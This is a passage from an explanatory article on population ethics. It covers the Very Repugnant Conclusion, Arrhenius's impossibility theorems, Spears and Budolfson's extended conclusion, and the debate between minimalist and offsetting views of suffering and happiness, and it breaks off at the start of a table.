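# The Very Repugnant Conclusion and Offsetting Views in Population Ethics

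## What the Very Repugnant Conclusion says and which principles lead to it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and how well their lives will go. Much of the work is a search for a population axiology, a theory that ranks populations, including those of different sizes, as better or worse. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is an awkward implication of many such theories. It is the claim that a world where everyone has an excellent life is worse than some world with any number of terrible lives, provided the second world also contains enough lives barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the conclusion and showed that it follows from a few principles that most people find hard to reject.

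Philosophers disagree about what the Very Repugnant Conclusion shows. Teo Ajantaival and Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering treat it as strong evidence against the idea that happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson argue in *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021) that every plausible view has an implication of the same kind.

### Basic concepts

A person's welfare level is how good or bad her whole life is for her, with zero as neutral. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) defines zero in terms of the parts of a life. A neutral part makes the life neither better nor worse for the person living it (for a hedonist, an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful), and a neutral life is exactly as good for her as a neutral part. An excellent life has very high positive welfare, a barely good life has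 very low positive welfare, and a terrible life has very negative welfare. Because these terms describe whole lives, a barely good life can be bland, or it can contain a lot of suffering and slightly more happiness.

Total utilitarianism, the simplest population axiology, says that one population is better than another if the sum of its members' welfare is larger. This implies that for any population of excellent lives, however large, a sufficiently enormous population of barely good lives would be better. Derek Parfit drew attention to this implication in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. For decades philosophers mostly took it for granted that a good theory should avoid it, but twenty-nine economists and philosophers argued in a joint article in *Utilitas* (2021) that a minimally adequate population ethics need not do so.

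On an offsetting view, such as total utilitarianism, enough independent goods, such as happiness, can outweigh independent bads, such as suffering. On a minimalist view, better only means less of what is bad, so there are no independent goods that could outweigh the bads. Views can also be Archimedean or lexical. On an Archimedean view, enough small goods always add up to more than a large good, and likewise for bads. On a lexical view, some goods or bads take priority over any amount of lesser ones, much as a dictionary places every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B. Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, describes two such claims, which a lexical view may combine: that enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones, and that enough terrible lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. A lexical view can still be an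 offsetting view, for instance if excellent lives can outweigh terrible lives but barely good lives cannot.

### Arrhenius's definition and a worked sum

In *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius (2003) replaced Parfit's comparison with a harsher one. In the 2011 wording, for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, and any number of lives with very negative welfare, there is a population made up of those terrible lives and some number of barely good lives that is better than the excellent population, other things being equal. "Other things being equal" sets aside anything besides welfare that might affect how good a world is. The number of barely good lives is chosen last, so it can be as large as needed to make the second population better, however many excellent and terrible lives were chosen first.

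Arrhenius thinks the Very Repugnant Conclusion is much harder to accept than Parfit's conclusion. Parfit's larger world contains only lives barely worth living, while the larger world here also contains people who suffer horribly. Arrhenius adds that someone who gives more moral weight to suffering than to positive welfare could accept Parfit's conclusion and reject this one.

A small calculation can test that remark. Suppose one world contains ten billion people at +100, and another contains ten billion people at −100 and N people at +1. The first world has a total of 1 trillion and the second a total of N minus 1 trillion, so on total utilitarianism the second world is better once N exceeds 2 trillion. Without the terrible lives, N would have to exceed 1 trillion, so adding ten billion people in misery only doubles the number required.

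If suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness, the terrible lives contribute minus 1,000 trillion, and N need only exceed 1,001 trillion. With a weight of k, the threshold is (1 + k) trillion, which is finite whenever k is. Extra weight therefore raises the required population but does not block the conclusion, so Arrhenius's remark, on its most natural reading, is mistaken.

Some views can accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion while rejecting the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If terrible lives have lexical priority over barely good ones, no number of barely good lives can outweigh them. Parfit's conclusion can still hold on such a view, since his comparison contains no terrible lives. Another option is to cap the value of positive welfare, so that it rises with total positive welfare but never passes a ceiling, while suffering counts in full. Enough barely good lives still beat any given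 number of excellent ones, because their total welfare is larger and so their value is closer to the ceiling. But if the disvalue of suffering exceeds the ceiling, no number of barely good lives can make up for it. (A cap on barely good lives alone would block Parfit's conclusion as well, since the value of enough excellent lives would exceed it.) A drawback of capping all positive welfare is that, in a world already close to the ceiling, adding one slightly bad life would outweigh adding any number of excellent ones.

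### A proof that does not add up welfare

Arrhenius's theorems are meant to show that a theory can't avoid counterintuitive implications just by not summing welfare. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), an early paper by Arrhenius, shows that any theory based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. The main series consists of six other theorems, published between 2000 and 2011. Arrhenius points out that these six need only an ordering of lives from worse to better, and no particular way of measuring the distance between them.

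Thomas's 2016 note *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* shortens the long original proofs to a few lines each. The fifth theorem is the one that ends in the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Thomas numbers the welfare levels with consecutive integers. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely good, levels A, A+1 and A+2 are excellent, and the lowest level is that of a truly abominable life. The difference between neighbouring levels is about as much as eating a single gram of chocolate would add to a person's welfare.

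The theorem has four premises:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher welfare level is better.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone who already exists better off, and adding people with good lives, leaves the world at least as good as it was.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a loss of one small step for one person, whatever her level, is made up for if enough other people rise from barely good lives to excellent ones.
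- General Non-Elitism: a loss of one small step for one person is made up for if enough people who are worse off rise to the level she has dropped to.

The two trade-off principles hold regardless of which unaffected people also exist. Suppose the critic has picked n excellent lives and m terrible ones. The proof uses two further groups, B and C. The size of B depends on m and on how terrible the terrible lives are, and the size of C depends on n and B. The table shows everyone's welfare level at each stage.

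| Principle applied | Original n people | The m people | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A | do not exist | do not exist | do not exist |
| Egalitarian Dominance | A+1 | do not exist | do not exist | do not exist |
| Dominance Addition | A+2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | A+2 | terrible | A+2 | 1 |
| General Non-Elitism | 3 | terrible | 3 | 3 |

Raising the original people one level makes the world better, by Egalitarian Dominance. Raising them once more and adding everybody else at level 1 does not make it worse, by Dominance Addition. Thomas then applies General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly. The m people go down one small step at a time, from barely good lives to terrible ones, and with each step a new batch of people goes up from level 1 to A+2. These batches together form group B. Next, repeated use of General Non-Elitism brings everyone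 at A+2 down to level 3 while raising the very large group C from level 1 to level 3. No stage is worse than the one before it, and the first change is a strict improvement, so the final world, with m terrible lives and a great many barely good ones, is better than the original world of excellent lives.

Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition more cautiously, as the claim that the smaller population is not better than the enlarged one. The proof then shows only that the excellent world is not at least as good as the final one, which few people will find much easier to believe.

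The two trade-off principles also explain why it is so hard to accept Parfit's conclusion without accepting the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts Parfit's conclusion holds that a huge population at level 2 is better than the excellent world. General Non-Extreme Priority permits lowering m of these people to terrible lives in order to raise some of the others to excellent ones. General Non-Elitism then permits lowering the newly excellent lives to level 3 in order to raise those still at level 2 to level 3. The result is the world of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and it is at least as good as the original level 2 population, so it is also better than the excellent world. To resist this, she has to reject one of the principles or the small steps on which their repeated use depends. Since neither principle involves creating anyone, her disagreement is no longer about population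 size but about which gains to some people can outweigh large losses to others.

### Which premise each view gives up

On average utilitarianism, the population with higher average welfare is better. Its defenders reject Dominance Addition, since adding barely good lives to an excellent population can lower the average even if everyone already there gains a little. Critical-level views are additive, but a life counts in favour of a world only by the amount its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. If that threshold is above the welfare of barely good lives, adding such lives makes things worse, so Dominance Addition fails on these views too.

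Which principle a lexical view violates depends on where the break in the scale comes. If some good in excellent lives has priority over everything in barely good ones, General Non-Elitism fails, because no number of small gains to people with worse lives makes up for one person's loss of that good. If extreme suffering has priority over all goods, General Non-Extreme Priority fails, because no number of people raised to excellent lives makes up for one person pushed into extreme suffering. Defenders of lexical views can soften this result by denying that crossing the break is ever a small step.

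Minimalists also reject General Non-Extreme Priority. Moving people from barely good to excellent lives removes at most whatever was bad in the barely good lives, so it cannot in general compensate for pushing someone else deeper into misery. The simplest minimalist view, which counts only the welfare of people below zero, also conflicts with Egalitarian Dominance, because it ranks a world of excellent lives no higher than an equally large world of barely good ones. A minimalist who counts the suffering within every life can avoid that result where the better lives contain less suffering. But she will then reject Dominance Addition whenever the added lives contain suffering, even if they are good on balance.

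Dominance Addition is the premise that most people would question first, and Arrhenius concedes that the 2003 proof relied on a controversial principle. That premise is related to what Parfit called the Mere Addition Principle, on which adding good lives never makes a world worse. The sixth theorem replaces Dominance Addition with Weak Non-Sadism, the condition that there is some number of terrible lives such that adding them is never better than adding any number of people with good lives. Averagists and critical-level theorists have to reject this condition too. Doing so is much more embarrassing than rejecting Dominance Addition, because it means that, given a large, happy population, they will sometimes prefer adding people in agony to adding many more people whose lives are worth living.

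Thomas found a mistake in the proof of the sixth theorem. Arrhenius claimed that there is a single background population to which it is better to add any number of terrible lives, however bad, along with enough barely good lives, than to add any given number of excellent lives. The premises support only the weaker claim that each choice of terrible lives has some background population for which this is true. In Thomas's repaired proof, the background includes a group of excellent lives whose size depends on how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are. Thomas considers the repaired conclusion not much less repugnant than the original, but admits that the difference between the two is hard to grasp.

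A more philosophical worry about Weak Non-Sadism is that someone who thinks adding barely good lives can spoil an excellent world must already think such additions can be very bad. She may see no reason to grant that they are never worse than adding some fixed number of terrible lives. *Repugnance without Mere Addition*, a later paper in *Economics and Philosophy*, answers this worry with a theorem that requires only that a large population of terrible lives is, on its own, worse than any population of good lives. Average utilitarianism meets this requirement but still implies a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion about additions. If the background population is large and miserable enough, adding terrible lives plus a vast number of barely good ones raises the average more than adding a modest number of excellent lives does.

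Arrhenius's own proofs chain comparisons together, so they assume that "at least as good as" is transitive: whenever one population is at least as good as a second, which is in turn at least as good as a third, the first is also at least as good as the third. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned this assumption. Arrhenius replies in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* that the theorems can be proved without it. When the theorems are restated as claims about what a person ought to choose, they lead to a moral dilemma, a situation in which every available option is wrong.

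### Small steps and small risks

The most criticized assumption in the proofs is that a finite number of small steps can lead from excellent lives to barely good ones, and from barely good lives to terrible ones. Arrhenius considers whether welfare levels might be dense, with another level between any two. If they are, the proof can use a finite series of levels, spaced as closely as one likes. But this does not address the possibility that the scale has a gap that no series of small steps can cross. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, argues that the theorems fall short of their goal partly for this reason.

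Roger Crisp's story of Haydn and the oyster illustrates what a gap would be like. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer, who dies at 77, or the life of an oyster, which has mild, constant pleasure and lasts as long as the soul likes. Each additional day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people feel that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. One can model this by giving each life one score for higher goods, such as love, autonomy and meaning, and another for lower goods, such as mild pleasure, and comparing the scores for lower goods only when those for higher goods are tied. For populations, one adds up each score separately and compares the totals in the same order. If terrible lives score below zero on higher goods and barely good lives score zero, no number of barely good lives compensates for a terrible one, and the Very Repugnant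 Conclusion is false. Yet all the premises of the fifth and sixth theorems hold, as long as a "small" step is one that doesn't change the score for higher goods. Baker, who argues against lexical views, counts this among the reasons for their popularity.

One reason to doubt that welfare has such gaps is that a long enough series of seemingly small changes can turn the best life imaginable into a very long life of agony. Each change makes one second of the life slightly more painful or adds one second of pain. Defenders of a gap must hold that one of these tiny changes in experience produces an enormous drop in welfare, perhaps because the pain has crowded out everything else of value or has become unbearable. That is not absurd, since nobody has a settled theory of what welfare consists in, but goods like friendship seem to fade gradually under pain rather than disappear at a particular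 second.

Another reply grants that there is a gap in welfare but relies on the fact that risk can still increase in small steps. Suppose no number of gains to others could make up for one person's falling across the gap. Surely some number of other people's rising from barely good lives to excellent ones would still justify a minute increase in her chance of falling, say one in 10 to the power of 100. If a coin with that chance of heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the probability of even one head would still be below one in 10 to the power of 73. The same trade can then be repeated with new groups of beneficiaries until her fall is certain. By transitivity, the whole series is acceptable, so General Non-Extreme Priority holds across the gap. General Non-Elitism can be restored in the same way, and the proofs then work as before.

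A defender of a lexical view can refuse the first trade. If avoiding terrible lives takes priority over all lesser things, it is natural to give the same priority to avoiding any chance of one, however remote. This position is consistent and avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but it is demanding to live by. Almost any real decision slightly changes the probability that someone will have a terrible life, and if those changes always come first, lesser goods will hardly ever affect what we should choose.

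## Extended versions and whether any view avoids them

Average utilitarianism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion when people are added to a large, miserable population, but not under Arrhenius's original definition, which compares two complete worlds with nobody in common. Spears and Budolfson think this definition is too narrow because every real choice leaves some lives unchanged, at least those of the dead. They first argued this in a 2018 working paper, and the 2021 article adds formal results.

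Their wider definition allows an unaffected background population, which may be empty. A view implies the conclusion in this sense if, for any excellent lives and any terrible ones, there is some background to which it is better to add the terrible lives and enough barely good lives than to add the excellent lives. The change rests on the claim that if such a preference disqualifies a theory when nobody else exists, it also disqualifies the theory when somebody does. It is hard to see why the existence of unaffected people, such as the ancient Romans, would make the preference acceptable.

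### A theorem about unaffected people

The main theorem concerns rankings that are complete and transitive and that satisfy Anonymity, meaning that it does not matter who has which welfare level. The central axiom, Aggregation, is roughly that a small enough minority cannot sway the evaluation of a large enough population. If any group of people, however good or bad their lives are, is added to a large enough crowd of people who all have the same welfare, the combined population is worse than one of the same size in which everyone is slightly above the crowd's level, and better than one in which everyone is slightly below it.

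The theorem also requires one of two sign axioms, which give the zero level its moral meaning. Under the first, if two perfectly equal populations have positive welfare, one that is both larger and better off is better. Under the second, any perfectly equal population above zero is better than any perfectly equal population below zero, whatever their sizes. Every ranking that meets the theorem's conditions implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion in the wider sense.

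The proof applies Aggregation twice. Suppose that a barely good life has a welfare of 3 and that the critic has fixed the numbers of excellent and terrible lives. Choose a background population with everyone at 1, so large that adding the excellent lives gives a world worse than one of the same size with everyone at 1.5. Now add the terrible lives to the background instead, along with people at 3. With enough of these people, the world is better than one of the same size with everyone at 2.5, and it is also larger than the world with the excellent lives. A larger equal population at 2.5 is better than a smaller one at 1.5, so by transitivity the world with the terrible lives is better. Everyone in this background has a life worth living, so the result does not depend on a miserable past. (For a ranking that satisfies only the other sign axiom, a background at −1 works, since the two equal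 populations are then at −0.5 and 2.5.)

The theorem covers total and average utilitarianism, along with their prioritarian and egalitarian versions, which favour the worse off. It also covers variable-value views, which resemble total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones. Many economists had thought several of these views avoided repugnant conclusions.

Spears and Budolfson illustrate the problem for average utilitarianism with an example. Ten people live at welfare level −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. Adding the ten gives an average of (90 − 100)/20, or −0.5. Adding the 10,000 gives (0.01 − 100)/10,010, or about −0.01. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the 10,000 barely good lives higher, while total utilitarianism ranks adding the ten excellent ones higher, with a total of −10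 against −99.99. The example illustrates only Parfit's conclusion, because neither option adds terrible lives. But if we add ten people at −100 along with the 10,000, the average is about −0.11, which is still above −0.5, so average utilitarianism still ranks that option higher.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) shows that as the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare. If that average is −10, a new life just above zero counts for about +10 and a new life at −100 for about −90, so enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. If the average is well above the level of barely good lives, adding them makes things worse and the conclusion does not follow. Whether an averagist faces the conclusion in practice therefore depends on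 how well past people and animals have fared. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are at least orders of magnitude larger than the present human population, which makes the limiting case relevant to actual decisions.

The background population matters just as much for a newer ranking, which Sakamoto (2025) constructs in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*. The ranking avoids Parfit's conclusion and never prefers adding bad lives to adding good ones, while satisfying several standard axioms of welfare economics. A population's score is the sum of two terms. The first rises with (suitably transformed) total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The second is a kind of geometric mean of everyone's welfare. It favours excellent lives over a multitude of barely good ones, but drops to zero if anyone's welfare is at or below zero. But Sakamoto's definition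 of the Repugnant Conclusion includes no background population. If the background contains a single bad life, the geometric mean is zero whatever we add. Only the total-welfare term is left, so adding enough barely good lives, even with terrible lives alongside them, ranks above adding any given number of excellent ones.

An averagist could reject the conditional claim by arguing that unaffected people are relevant if average welfare is what matters. That reply is consistent, but it is a poor defence against the charge of repugnance, because adding thousands of nearly neutral lives to a miserable population raises the average without making any of the miserable people better off.

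### Tiny benefits to people who already exist

Some views escape the theorem. Critical-level views satisfy Aggregation but neither sign axiom. With a critical level of 5, for example, a hundred lives at 2 count for −300 and ten lives at 1 count for −40, so the smaller, worse-off population counts as better. Spears and Budolfson consider this at least as repugnant as Parfit's conclusion. Maximin and rank-discounted utilitarianism violate Aggregation because a single miserable person can greatly affect how they evaluate a population of any size. Maximin ranks populations by their worst-off member, while rank-discounted utilitarianism orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person less weight than the one before.

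To include such views, Spears and Budolfson define the Extended Very Repugnant Conclusion (XVRC). A tiny change either adds one barely good life or raises one person's welfare by the same small amount. A view implies the XVRC if, however good the excellent lives and however bad the terrible ones, there is some background for which the view ranks creating the terrible lives and making enough tiny changes above creating the excellent lives. The critic sets a minimum number of each kind of life, and the proof may use more. Nobody may receive more than one tiny change, which prevents many tiny changes from adding up to a large benefit for one person, such as being lifted from agony to bliss.

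Maximin provides a simple case. Suppose one person is at −101, and we can either add a million people at +100 or add a million people at −100 while raising the first person to −100.5. Maximin favours the second option because the worst-off person is half a point better off.

Proposition 1 generalizes this. Besides completeness, transitivity and Anonymity, it assumes continuity (very small changes in welfare do not make the ranking jump) and the Pareto principle, on which a change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement. A ranking must also satisfy either Aggregation or a weaker axiom, Minimal Equality Preference. Under the weaker axiom, a few very happy people cannot raise the evaluation of a large population much, but a few miserable people may drag it down. Every ranking that meets these conditions, including critical-level views and rank-discounted utilitarianism, implies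 the XVRC. Maximin violates the Pareto principle, so Spears and Budolfson treat it separately and find that it also implies the XVRC. They know of no ranking defended in population economics that avoids it.

Because they do not believe that every possible ranking is repugnant, they infer that the XVRC cannot be repugnant in itself, and that the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which differs from it so little, is not repugnant either. They conclude that economists and philosophers should stop requiring theories to avoid such conclusions and should choose between theories on other grounds. For policy, they suggest checking whether a recommendation holds up under several rankings.

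The argument is weakest in claiming that the two conclusions differ so little. For views that violate Aggregation, the proof uses a vast background population whose members are all slightly worse off than the terrible lives. One option raises each of them by a tiny amount and creates newcomers at the same terrible level. The other leaves them where they are and creates excellent lives. The benefits in the first option are slight relief for people in agony, whereas those in the Very Repugnant Conclusion are the slight net goods in lives that would otherwise not have existed. Someone can find the first trade much less objectionable than the second. If every theory has some conclusion of this kind, avoiding them all cannot be a requirement, but some theories may still have worse ones than others.

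Spears and Budolfson also co-wrote *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement with twenty-nine authors. Besides holding that a theory need not avoid Parfit's conclusion, the statement says that a theory's other properties deserve weight and may prove decisive, and that deriving the conclusion from plausible principles gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. It takes no position on whether the conclusion is true, or on whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

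Some of them distrust the intuition against the conclusion, because we cannot grasp very large numbers, may imagine ourselves among the people we are comparing, and may mistake a barely good life for a bad one. Others rely on the argument about unaffected people, or think the case is too remote from practice to matter. Someone could agree with all of this and still reject any theory that implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because although she may well misjudge the value of trillions of barely good lives, she is right that the other lives it involves are terrible.

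### Does negative utilitarianism escape?

Negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimize suffering or frustration, does not appear in the 2021 article, but Spears discussed it in the comments under Pablo's post *Spears & Budolfson, 'Repugnant conclusions'* (2021) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Spears wrote that versions that count only lives below zero escape the main theorem but fall under Proposition 1. Strictly, the proposition does not cover them, because it assumes the Pareto principle, which these versions violate by being indifferent to gains above zero. They still imply the XVRC, because slight relief for enough people below zero outweighs any given number of new terrible lives.

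Another commenter, Guillaume Chauvat, had in mind a different version, on which no life can be above zero because satisfying a preference only removes a frustration. Spears replied that this is total utilitarianism on a restricted range of welfare levels, so the theorem would apply, though the excellent and barely good populations are impossible. Spears added that those populations are impossible anyway, because past and present people are not all equally well off and do not all have lives worth living, and saw this as one more reason to give the Repugnant Conclusion less importance.

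The commenter antimonyanthony objected that physical and metaphysical impossibility differ. The commenter argued that we study such cases because real decisions about the long-term future may resemble them, and that negative utilitarianism would never recommend a future of torture plus slightly happy lives over a future of perfectly happy ones. The commenter granted that negative utilitarianism has unpalatable implications of its own, but thought that some people would find the Very Repugnant Conclusion worse. This reply seems right. If no life can be above zero, the theorem does not apply to trading terrible lives for good ones. Spears's point is also hard to reconcile with the article, which introduces background populations so that the comparisons apply to a world with an unequal and partly unhappy history.

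### Ajantaival's comparison

Ajantaival argues for minimalist views in the chapter *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* (2022, revised 2024). Minimalists understand welfare as the absence of problems such as frustration or craving, and they avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they recognize no independent goods. The original XVRC assumes positive welfare that adds up across people, so Ajantaival constructs a minimalist counterpart in which the tiny changes are reductions in suffering. On an Archimedean minimalist view, adding any number of terrible lives is an improvement if it slightly eases the suffering of enough other people. Such a view also implies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that enough slightly bad lives are worse than any given number of terrible ones.

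Ajantaival identifies three features that make these conclusions repugnant. Two of them are that some people endure unbearable suffering so that others can have goods that relieve nobody's burden, and that the benefits are trivial. Spears and Budolfson stress the triviality.

The remaining source is the rollercoaster life, which combines extreme happiness and extreme suffering and comes out slightly positive. A life with 1,000 units of happiness and 999 of suffering has a welfare of +1, so under total utilitarianism it is exactly as good as a bland life at +1. The earlier sum set more than two trillion people at +1 against ten billion at −100. Its total stays the same if all two trillion also endure torture, as long as each life still comes to +1. Budolfson and Spears pointed out in 2018 that a tiny improvement could consist of a great deal of extra agony and slightly more extra happiness.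 Many offsetting views also allow a Very Repugnant Conclusion within one person, where a long run of mild pleasures outweighs the agony in that person's life.

Ajantaival sets out the implications in three tables, one for Archimedean views and two for lexical views, with and without a sharp break between bearable and unbearable suffering. The main entries are these:

| Type of view | Implication | Offsetting | Minimalist |
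|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedean | Very Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | No |
| Archimedean | Add terrible lives to make many people slightly happier | Yes | No |
| Archimedean | Add terrible lives to reduce many people's suffering slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Archimedean | Reverse Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Lexical | Add terrible lives to give many people a higher good | Yes | No |
| Lexical | Add any amount of bearable suffering to reduce unbearable suffering | Yes | Yes |

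The second row includes the case Vinding calls "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful", in which the people who benefit are already extremely happy. Every row also has a rollercoaster version, which only offsetting views imply. The lexical offsetting views in the tables let higher goods, but not lower ones, make up for unbearable suffering.

Archimedean minimalists must still accept terrible lives for the sake of trivial changes. Lexical minimalists do not, since they give priority to preventing unbearable suffering. If the threshold between bearable and unbearable suffering is sharp, they must prefer any amount of suffering just below it to a little suffering just above it, which may look arbitrary. If unbearableness comes in degrees, they need only say that no amount of clearly bearable suffering is as bad as clearly unbearable suffering. That implication has none of the three sources of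 repugnance, and many people would accept it outright.

Ajantaival has a better case than Spears and Budolfson on the point they dispute. Slight relief for people who are suffering is a more serious reason for action than slight pleasures for people who are not, so the minimalist XVRC is less repugnant than the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The broader claim that minimalist views are better overall is less secure, because the comparison does not count leaving happy lives uncreated as a loss.

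Ajantaival defends this omission with a thought experiment in which you decide whether to create happy people who will never affect anyone else, and then forget having made the decision. He thinks that failing to create them then no longer seems bad, and that phrases like "full of love and accomplishment" mislead us because we associate them with people who benefit others. The exercise is useful, but many people will still think that a world with such lives is better than an empty one. Minimalists and their opponents disagree mainly about whether that is true, so a comparison that leaves the question out cannot settle which side has the more plausible view.

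Ajantaival also says that the minimalist implications are a proper subset of the offsetting ones. This is true of the cases in the tables, but not in general. A minimalist who counts all suffering must rank an empty world above a world of ten billion excellent lives with one headache each, and total utilitarianism does not imply this. If she is also Archimedean, enough headaches are worse than a lifetime of torture, so a world containing only one torture victim is better than a large enough world of excellent lives with a headache in each. This difference is not visible in the entry for the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, because a slightly bad life contains more bad than good for a total utilitarian but can be a wonderful life with a headache for the minimalist.

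Lexical minimalists can deny that headaches add up to torture, but they too must prefer the empty world to the excellent lives with headaches. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that people who are not minimalists can reach a similar position. Suppose that some number m of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If the ranking is complete and transitive and ignores unaffected people, then even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than some number k of them, then m tortured lives would be no worse than m times k slightly bad ones. Suppose also that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of good lives. Then no number of good lives, however excellent, can make up for one tortured life.

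Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of this result is its apparent support for human extinction, since the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. A defender could define a tortured life so strictly that perhaps nobody will ever live one, or point out that a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what we ought to do. Still, this apparent support for extinction is a serious problem for the views that do best in Ajantaival's tables, and none of those tables compares a populated world with an empty one.

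## Whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering

Minimalists deny that happiness can make up for extreme suffering because they deny that there are independent goods. A less drastic position is that happiness has value but cannot outweigh some suffering. Toby Ord distinguishes four views in a 2013 essay, which the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes and disputes in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. Under absolute negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Under the lexical version, happiness also counts, but no amount of it outweighs even slight suffering. Under the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh lesser amounts of suffering, but not amounts beyond some threshold. Under the weak version, suffering counts for more than happiness, at some exchange rate. The weak version is an offsetting view and still implies the Very Repugnant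 Conclusion.

### Trade-offs people accept for themselves

People's choices about their own lives are the most familiar evidence for offsetting. Max Alexander, in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, gives the example of letting someone punch you fairly hard for $1,000. The punch still hurts, but what you do with the money can make it worthwhile. If such choices are reasonable, happiness can compensate for some suffering. An impartial view, which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, then seems bound to allow the same trade between different people.

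Minimalists can reinterpret many of these choices. People accept the pain of surgery to avoid worse pain later, and $1,000 may relieve a lot of worry. The reinterpretation is less convincing when someone with no worries eats a painfully hot curry because it is delicious. A minimalist has to say that the curry is worthwhile only because it satisfies a craving or prevents some other discomfort.

Even if the curry shows that pleasure can compensate for pain, that is far from enough to support the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The curry's pain is mild, and the person who suffers it also gets the pleasure, whereas in the Very Repugnant Conclusion the people with terrible lives get nothing in return. Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired negative utilitarianism, denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure".

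The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* collects cases in which one person's pleasure does not seem to justify another's pain. Jamie Mayerfeld compares giving surgical patients anaesthesia with developing a drug that gives already happy people equally intense extra pleasure. In a case from T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped in agony in a transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast that millions are enjoying. Most people would choose the anaesthesia and stop the broadcast. But neither case shows that some suffering is beyond compensation, because a weak negative utilitarian can also choose the anaesthesia, and many people who would stop the broadcast may think that leaving the technician there wrongs him, whatever the total of pleasure and pain.

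In Hastings-Woodhouse's *Aaron Bergman and Max Alexander debate the Very Repugnant Conclusion*, Bergman imagines a perfectly rational, self-interested being who will live through every life in a world and knows exactly what each experience is like. He thinks this being would not accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture for any amount of happiness afterwards. He infers that a total utilitarian should not accept the trade when different people would experience the torture and the happiness either.

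Bergman also argues that total utilitarianism does not by itself imply offsetting. Its premises require adding up welfare impartially, but they do not establish that welfare behaves like ordinary numbers. Welfare could instead have two scores, as in the model of Haydn and the oyster, with the first now measuring only extreme suffering. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows when a single numerical scale can represent preferences about risky options, does not rule this out because it assumes continuity. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for a better prize, which is false on a lexical view.

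The logical point is right, but the thought experiment is less decisive. We can vividly fear torture, but a billion years of bliss and a trillion feel much the same to us, so we may refuse the offer partly because we fail to grasp how much bliss it includes. We may also underestimate how bad torture is, because people who think about it are usually comfortable at the time, and we remember that a pain was severe much better than we remember what it was like.

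### Small hells and micro pleasures

The trade-offs so far challenge offsetting views, but minimalists face hard cases too. For example, an Archimedean minimalist prefers a few lives of torture to a large enough number of excellent lives that each include a headache. Critics describe this as choosing a small hell over a near-perfect paradise.

Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* that the case is easy to misdescribe. A pinprick during a blissful afternoon might only reduce someone's pleasure from 100 units to 90, which isn't suffering. The objection requires a moment at −1 between moments at +100. If we think of each moment of experience as having its own subject, the paradise then contains a huge number of victims who suffer mildly.

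Vinding pairs the objection with "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful", in which everyone in a vast utopia has 100 units of pleasure at every moment except one, when they have 99. An Archimedean offsetting view implies that adding a group of maximally hellish lives would be good if it raised that one moment to 100 for enough people. Vinding considers this worse than choosing the small hell, because nobody in the utopia was suffering. This is a fair point about the purpose of the hellish lives, but choosing the small hell also means giving up all the happiness in the paradise. For anyone who values happiness, that is a further loss that doesn't occur in Vinding's case.

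Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, tries to find a counterexample to negative utilitarianism that has no analogue for classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure minus pain. Gustafsson posted the draft online in June 2022 and does not appear to have published it in a journal. The draft's main case is "Bliss versus Torture". Vinding answers with two cases in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. In all three cases, the same people exist for the same time whichever option we choose.

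The table gives the population at which each theory recommends the option with the century of torture. For illustration, suppose a pinprick or micro pain lasts one second and counts for −1, a micro pleasure lasts one second and counts for +1, and each second of torture counts for −1,000. A century has about 3.16 billion seconds, so a century of torture counts for about −3.16 trillion.

| Case | First option | Second option | Theory that recommends the second | Population needed |
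|---|---|---|---|---|
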